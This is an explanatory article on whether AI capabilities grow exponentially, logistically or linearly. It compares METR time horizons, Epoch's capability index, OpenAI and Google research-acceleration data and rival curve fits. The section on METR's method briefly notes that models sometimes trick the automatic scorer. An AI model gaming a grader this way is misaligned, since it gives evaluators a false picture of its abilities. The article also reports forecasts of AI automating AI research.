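# Must AI Capabilities and Adoption Grow Exponentially, or Could They Grow Slowly and Steadily?

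## What exponential, steady and slow growth mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in recent years, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce software. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about how the improvement will continue. Some expect the models' abilities to keep doubling at regular intervals, or at shorter and shorter ones. Others expect progress to level off, or think the models will improve quickly while offices and hospitals change at their usual pace. The answer affects how many data centres are worth building and how much time people have to prepare.

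Every side of this dispute uses the word "exponential". In mathematics, it means one particular rule of growth, and a quantity that follows this rule can still grow very slowly.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 200 after ten years.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the amount added grows along with the total. Starting from 100, growth of 10% a year gives 110 after one year, 121 after two and 259 after ten. Growth of 100% a year, which means doubling every year, turns 100 into 102,400 in ten years. The doubling time stays fixed however large the quantity becomes. At 10% a year, it takes a little over seven years to go from 100 to 200, and just as long to go from one million to two million.

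Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid. It starts out like exponential growth, but the percentage growth rate shrinks as the quantity nears a ceiling. In the usual formula, the growth rate at any moment is the starting rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling that is still unfilled. Take yearly doubling again, this time with a ceiling of 10,000. After three years the quantity is 773, compared with 800 under unlimited doubling, a difference that would be hard to detect in slightly noisy measurements. It passes half the ceiling soon after the sixth year. At this inflection point, the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. By the tenth year the quantity is just below 10,000 and has almost stopped growing.

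In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In the simplest version, the rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. A quantity that starts at 100 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year reaches 200 after five years and 1,000 after nine. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at ten years the formula has no finite value. Nothing in the physical world becomes infinite, so a real process can follow such a rule only for a limited time. People use this model when they think the results of growth speed up further growth.

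| Rule, from a start of 100 | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 a year (linear) | 150 | 200 |
| Adds 2% a year (exponential) | 110 | 122 |
| Adds 10% a year (exponential) | 161 | 259 |
| Doubles every year (exponential) | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| Doubles at first, ceiling of 10,000 (logistic) | 2,750 | just under 10,000 |
| 10% a year at first, percentage rising with size (hyperbolic) | 200 | no finite value |

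Growth of 2% a year is exponential, but it takes 35 years to double anything. In the table, it falls far behind the linear rule and would overtake it only after about 135 years. "Exponential" describes the shape of a curve, so readers also need a doubling time to know how fast it grows. "Steady" is ambiguous too. People call an economy that grows by 2% a year steady, even though its growth is exponential. But those who expect steady progress in AI often mean linear progress, with about the same improvement each year.

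Journalists and commentators tend to use "exponential" more loosely. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains it as a number that "keeps going up faster", but other kinds of growth also fit that description. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on goes up faster every year, but its percentage growth peaks at 25% and then falls.

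Ethan Mollick, a Wharton management professor who writes about AI, used "exponential" eight times in a 2026 essay, although he had already conceded in a social media post that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to that essay, examines what follows from this concession. One of Mollick's charts drew an exponential curve with a doubling time of 237 days through scores on GDPval, a test in which professional judges compare the work of AI systems with that of human experts. The curve reached 87% in early March and would have passed 100% around 21 April, but no score on that test can exceed 100%. Any score with a maximum, in AI or elsewhere, can follow an exponential curve only for a while.

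### Capability, use and economic output

Even someone who uses "exponential" strictly has to say what is growing. Axios describes the AI boom as a bet on curves steepening at once in the technology, demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data. Three quantities matter most to how fast AI will change the world, and people switch between them in public debate.

The most discussed kind of AI growth is growth in what models can do. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled professional. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts it at four minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Use of AI can also grow, both in adoption, the share of people or firms that use it at all, and in intensity, how much of their work they do with it. A third kind of growth is in what this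 use adds to economic output.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites figures that show how much measures of AI's progress can differ. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (Both ends of that range imply that AI raised output by about a quarter during the hours people used it.) Someone who hears only the 40% figure will think the technology had got much further than someone who hears only the productivity figure, even though both figures are accurate.

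The quantities also differ in how far they can grow. The share of adults who use AI cannot exceed 100%, whereas economic output has no such ceiling. A share of 40% can double only once, to 80%. Adoption therefore has to follow something like an S-shaped curve, even if the models improve without limit.

The same process can produce differently shaped curves, depending on which quantity is charted. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponential growth in resources would produce linear growth in intelligence. Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". His company sells the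 product, and this claim is much harder to check than the first. If both claims are right, spending would grow exponentially, intelligence linearly, and value faster than either.

If Ramez Naam's findings hold up, AI capability grows at one rate on tidy tasks with a clear right answer and at another on ordinary, messy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam, a futurist and novelist, compared forecasts based on test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the tasks AI could complete at these companies were far shorter than the forecasts implied. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating from the test results would predict.

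### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

"AI is growing exponentially" can mean that growth has been exponential so far, that it will stay exponential for some years, that it must stay exponential, or that society will change at the same speed. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

To show that growth has been exponential, an analyst needs measurements that span many doublings, in a unit with no upper limit, and has to check whether another curve fits them equally well. The most commonly cited evidence is the series of time horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's data and reports that the time horizon of the best available models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023 on. These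 rates equal growth of about 3.6 times a year for the whole period and 6.9 times a year for the recent one, whereas a pure exponential has a single doubling time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper.

A good fit to past data is not enough to show that growth will stay exponential for some years, because a logistic curve looks like doubling for most of its early phase. Ge and colleagues grant that data alone cannot rule out either their own view or the exponential one. Knowing what drives the growth is a better guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) makes this point with the example of an epidemic. A forecaster who knows how quickly the infection spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many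 people can still catch it can estimate when the doubling will end. For AI, the matching facts concern computing power, money, electricity and the supply of research ideas, including those that AI systems contribute.

Many published extrapolations assume a constant doubling time without justifying it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a doubling time of seven months into growth of over 200% a year, and then into systems more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain just over ten seven-month periods, but it doesn't show that the doubling time will stay at seven months. The thousandfold increase is also in the length of tasks a system can do, and a system that can do tasks a thousand times as long isn't necessarily a thousand times as capable.

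No run of past data, however long, could establish that AI growth *must* stay exponential. That would take an argument that nothing can interrupt the process, and a single plausible interruption is enough to defeat it. Axios lists several, including a shortage of power or water for data centres, a financial panic, a war and public disillusion with the technology. Governments or companies might also decide to go slower. Over an unlimited future, the claim that growth must stay exponential is false, because physical limits eventually end all exponential growth. For the same reason, AI progress must flatten eventually, but this doesn't establish when. Astral Codex Ten collects cases in which forecasters predicted a flattening too early. Its first example is the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, and it also includes years of official predictions that the growth of solar power was about to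 level out.

To judge whether society will change as fast as AI models improve, we need surveys of AI use, records of working hours, productivity statistics, and the history of how earlier technologies spread. A steep rise in model scores does not show whether a hospital has changed its procedures. For society to keep pace, every step between a better model and higher output would also have to speed up. Somebody has to build a product, a firm has to buy it, staff have to learn to use it, and in many fields a regulator has to approve it.

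### The main positions

Those who expect continued doubling treat the past trend as the best available guide to the next several years. The usual projection, given in Glenn Zorpette's IEEE Spectrum article *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially*, is that if the pace continues until 2030, models will complete in hours tasks that take a person a month. Mollick later made a stronger claim in *The twilight of the chatbots* (One Useful Thing, 2026), writing that several measures of AI's ability to do real work are rising at a "better than exponential rate".

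People who expect self-accelerating progress think that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so that the growth rate itself rises, as it does in hyperbolic growth. In the scenario *AI 2027*, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), this loop carries AI past human level in mid-2027. The newest evidence for this view comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.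 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that, after the assessment came out, the *AI 2027* forecasters said an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below one half.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. Naam expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself.

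The levelling-off position holds that the recent surge is the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the surge to one innovation, training models to reason step by step, and expect the gains to fade unless new breakthroughs follow. They consider this outcome plausible, but continued exponential growth plausible too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, is more doubtful about a stall. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, he says hitting a wall is a "clear possibility" but calls it a minority scenario.

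Finally, some people expect AI capabilities to improve quickly but adoption to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known proponents of this view, treat inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications as separate processes with different timescales. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, however quickly the methods improve.

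## How AI capability is measured, and how the unit changes the curve

Nearly everyone in this dispute relies on the same two measures of AI capability. METR's time horizon has grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model, has risen by a roughly constant number of points. Both cover the same series of models, so whether a chart of AI progress curves upwards or follows a straight line depends on which measure it plots.

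### How METR measures a time horizon

AI researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder benchmark that replaces the old one can't be compared with earlier scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by timing people on very easy and very hard tasks and using the times as a common scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) combined 66 software tasks of one to 30 seconds with two harder collections: HCAST, which has longer tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

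METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the time horizon is measured. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on every task, checks for runs in which the model tricked the automatic scorer, and fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

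On this curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (H/t)^s, where t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. A task as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of success, and a task a quarter as long has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. This is about what METR found in 2025. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, the best models of the time had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

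A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so two hours is what a new hire or a freelancer would need. Somebody who knows the project would probably be faster.

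Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objects that 50% is a low bar. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. If the formula held at those levels, with s still at 1, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 50 minutes at 95% and ten minutes at 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50%. The formula supports this expectation if s stays the same from one model to the next, because every horizon then grows by the same percentage.

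### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of these values in round numbers. The values depend on which tasks METR uses. METR's explanatory notes still give GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee gives three hours from the current chart, which is based on a larger set of tasks.

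The latest values are also much less certain than the early ones. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few tasks to mark an upper limit. The confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set.

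METR has since built a harder set of tasks. Its November report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The most specific figures are third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

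A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis of METR's data, found the same annual rate, up from roughly threefold before 2024.

The new results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a computer can check, and developers have made their largest recent gains by training models on problems that have such answers.

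### How Epoch builds one score from many tests

Epoch starts from existing benchmarks and does not time anyone. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different exams. Every model gets a capability score C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), which gives 50% when capability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty. Epoch adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, provided that their benchmarks are linked through other models' scores.

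The formula contains only differences between C and D, so it doesn't fix the zero or the size of a point. Epoch fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the best score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by about 15 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports an Epoch estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which comes from an internal version of the index.

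METR's formula has almost the same structure as Epoch's. In both, the log odds of success depend on the gap between a model's capability and a task's difficulty. METR expresses difficulty as the logarithm of human working time, and capability as the logarithm of the model's time horizon. If both methods track the same underlying progress, linear growth in the ECI should correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

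### One kind of progress in three shapes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of AI forecasts, Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting ECI points into time horizons. He reports that among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon each year.

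In Naam's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. The table below starts from that horizon and assumes a gain of 15 points a year. It also shows the score on a hypothetical benchmark where each 15-point gain triples the odds of success.

| Points gained | 80% time horizon | Odds of success on the benchmark | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |
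| 15 | 32 hours | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 30 | 256 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 45 | 2,048 hours | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 60 | 16,384 hours | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The points grow linearly and the horizon exponentially, from half a working day to about eight working years. The benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, with gains of 15, 25, 25 and 15 percentage points. Nothing about the models differs between the columns. (The table only illustrates the units. Whether the 15 points a year will continue is a separate matter.)

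Splained's reply to Ethan Mollick takes scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, as evidence that improvement in AI is slowing, because they rose from about 12% to about 94% and then flattened. But a percentage score flattens near the top whether the underlying capability is slowing or still rising at a steady rate, so the flattening alone can't show which is happening. Splained has a stronger case against drawing exponential curves through such scores.

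Small differences in points become large differences in task length. At Epoch's 14 points a year, the horizon grows sevenfold each year, and at OpenAI's 16.4 it grows almost tenfold. After three years, it has grown about 340-fold at the first rate and 920-fold at the second. A forecaster who works in points would call the two estimates close, even though the faster one leads to task lengths nearly three times as long.

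### Whether there is a natural unit

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability has no obvious unit comparable to the kilogram. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but Lewis argues that it can't show how much better, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none.

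Hours are easier to justify than most units because they mean something outside the test. An employer deciding how much work to give an AI at once can use a time horizon directly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, so task length captures much of what makes a task hard for AI.

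But an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. METR observed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has a 50% chance of finishing 693. The same improvement can equally be described as a tenfold increase in the horizon, a fall in the error rate to a tenth of what it was, or a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the share of correct steps.

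The ECI does not depend on human speed, but it does depend on Epoch's choice of benchmarks and of an S-shaped formula. Epoch does not use release dates to calculate the scores, and it found that they rise in a straight line over time. Naam therefore goes too far in describing the index as designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. However, a different formula would space the scores differently for the same test results, so the straight line depends partly on the formula Epoch chose.

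METR has also measured AI capability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Percentage growth can't be calculated from a starting point of zero, so these results can't yet show whether progress is exponential.

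None of these units is the natural one. "The time horizon has grown exponentially" is a well-supported statement, but only about task lengths.

### Ordinary workplace tasks

METR's 170 or so original tasks came mostly from software and AI research. *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech, describes the group's much broader study, led by Matthias Mertens, with Neil Thompson as senior author. The researchers took thousands of realistic tasks from across the US economy, had more than 40 language models attempt them, and asked people who work in the relevant fields to judge the results.

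One study examined whether AI abruptly becomes capable of one group of tasks after another, like a crashing wave, or improves at most tasks together, like a rising tide. The results showed a rising tide. Success rates rose smoothly, and longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models than shorter ones.

Length matters much more on METR's tasks. If s is 1 and the horizon grows eightfold a year, the success rate on a given task goes from 11% to 50% in one year and to 89% in the next. People who do that task for a living might well experience this as a wave. The smooth rise in the MIT study gives them more warning, but a smooth rise can still be fast, and it is consistent with exponential growth because exponential curves are smooth too.

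The weak effect of length also makes the time horizon a poor unit for this kind of work. Suppose a better model triples the odds of success on every task. If each doubling of length halves the odds, the 50% horizon triples. If each doubling cuts the odds by only a tenth, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by more than a thousand. The thousandfold figure would mostly reflect how gently success falls with length, rather than how much the model improved. For office tasks like these, the plain success rate is more informative.

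### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Two AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted these tasks by how long a person would probably need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

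The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, which ranged from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%. A single time horizon for OpenAI's research would average over these differences.

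Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that the end-to-end process of AI research is not accelerating significantly. It adds that AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

Naam converted the two companies' charts into 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Using ECI scores and the five-point rule, Naam then estimated that METR's benchmark would show horizons of roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). Other estimates are even further from the workplace figures. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

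### What the gap consists of

Some of the gap comes from the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with or against other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake severely. By contrast, researchers at OpenAI delegate whatever they happen to need, including vague or impossible requests.

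The human times also differ. METR mostly measures how long contractors who are new to the code take, while OpenAI estimates the times, and its own staff know their code well. If OpenAI's estimates are for people like them, a job it puts at 15 minutes could take one of METR's contractors well over an hour. Naam notes that a newcomer could take as much as ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. Correcting for a full factor of ten would leave benchmark estimates three to four times too long, which is still a real discrepancy, but only about two doublings. Estimates of human time can also be very uncertain. Epoch had Claude Opus 4.7 build a software package that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks, according to One Useful Thing. The top of that range is more than eight times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one task is as large as a year of progress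 at 15 points.

Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. These adjustments favour the models, so without them the gap would be wider. The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker, because the six and nine hours are estimates rather than measurements. They come from applying the five-point rule to newer models, which may not follow it.

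Even a large gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work need not slow growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, so at 15 points a year, AI's ability to do real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months but grow just as fast. Kwa and colleagues' data offer some support for this. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, messy tasks were harder for AI than neat ones, but models improved at a similar rate on both. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels.

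Naam replies that the gap is widening, and points to the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. That evidence covers four months at one company, and Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't confirm the trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned what agents are good at.

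OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. It assumes that success follows METR's type of curve, and it treats tasks in the two-to-four-hour group as taking about 2 hours 50 minutes and those in the four-to-eight-hour group as taking 5 hours 40 minutes. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values are far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported, so these estimates could easily be far off. But they suggest how Naam's finding could be right even if progress on real work hadn't stalled. Agents became much better at long tasks, which they had mostly failed, but barely more reliable on short ones. An employer who can check results and try again would have seen progress almost as fast as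 the benchmark trend, while one who needs the work to be right four times out of five would have noticed little change.

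## What fitting curves to past progress can and cannot show

Any number of curves will pass through two points, but METR's series of time horizons includes over a dozen record-setting models since 2019, and it lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Kwa and colleagues first fitted an exponential to 12 such models, and it accounted for at least 96% of the variation. Linear and hyperbolic curves fit much worse. As for an S-curve, they wrote that it was "essentially impossible to predict" when the horizon would level off, or whether it would. This difficulty follows from the formula for a logistic curve.

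### Why an early S-curve looks like doubling

A logistic curve with ceiling K, early growth rate g and inflection point t0 has the formula

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t0))).

Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters. The curve then almost coincides with the plain exponential E(t) = K × e^(g(t − t0)). Dividing the first by the second gives

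L(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(g(t − t0))).

One early doubling time before the inflection point, the exponential term in this ratio is 1/2, so the ratio is 2/3 and the logistic curve is 33% below the exponential. This shortfall always equals the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached, and the curve's growth rate is below its early rate by the same percentage. The table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

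| Time | Shortfall against the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Three doublings before the inflection | 11% | 4.5 months |
| Two doublings before | 20% | 5 months |
| One doubling before | 33% | 6 months |
| At the inflection | 50% | 8 months |
| One doubling after | 67% | 12 months |

METR (2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 138 minutes on its original tasks, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281. If the exponential trend predicted 138 minutes, a model at the inflection point would have a horizon half as long, 69 minutes, which is still inside the interval.

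A trend line pools many models, so it can reveal a slowdown that no single measurement would. But the line also depends on which tasks are used to test the models. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An approaching ceiling would change the doubling time by about as much. An S-curve that started out doubling every 131 days would be doubling every 164 days by the time it was two doublings from its inflection.

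All this assumes that the slowdown follows the logistic formula, with growth easing off gently from the start. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-curves that stay exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until one of them reaches that point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before then couldn't tell them apart. Some real limits probably work like this. A limited electricity supply, for example, doesn't slow growth until the spare capacity is used up. Even when growth is logistic, data from the early and middle stages leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows.

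METR's data have the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four shapes to them: steady exponential growth in the horizon, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and a levelling-off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. One of the accelerating curves reaches a horizon of 125 years in December 2029 on average and the exponential in July 2032, while the levelling-off curve almost never gets there. Someone from METR objected that the analysis left out models from before 2023 or so, which might have separated the four shapes. The author added those models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

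### An inflection point in June 2025

It was therefore reasonable for Ge and colleagues to try an S-curve. They fitted it to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025. They also tried multiplying two S-curves together, one for a model's base ability and one for what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. In this version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

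The paper compares the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between curve and data. The right-hand column below shows the square root of this error, which is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-shaped | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
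| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Much of the single S-curve's large apparent lead comes from scoring the curves by squared error in minutes. A 20% error is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, but only about one minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Squaring these errors makes the newer model count roughly a thousand times as much. Ge and colleagues chose their S-curve to minimise this kind of error, so the half-dozen newest models determined nearly everything about it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, where a 20% error counts the same for every model, so its curve does badly on a measure it was not fitted to minimise.

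The last row of the table shows that the table is at least partly a comparison of fitting methods. The curve in that row, a product of two exponentials, includes METR's curve as a special case, because setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero leaves a single exponential. If all the curves had been fitted to the same target, its error could not have been larger than that of METR's curve, but it is over eight times as large.

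The authors say much of this themselves. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison "not fair". They also say that multiplying base ability by reasoning is an assumption that still needs a lot of checking. They say their aim was to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, is worded more strongly. Its subtitle states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, and its abstract keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed.

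The single S-curve implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the record-setting models on either side of 6 June 2025 were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. The preprint, dated 9 February 2026, doesn't include this model. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.5 estimate started at 110 minutes, so a defender of the S-curve could still have called the result noise.

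That defence became much harder to make on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours. METR's larger set of tasks accounts for a little of the increase. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by as much would take it to about five hours, the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. The single S-curve had therefore failed in February, and in May Claude Mythos Preview ruled out even the version with the raised ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, all of it above five hours.

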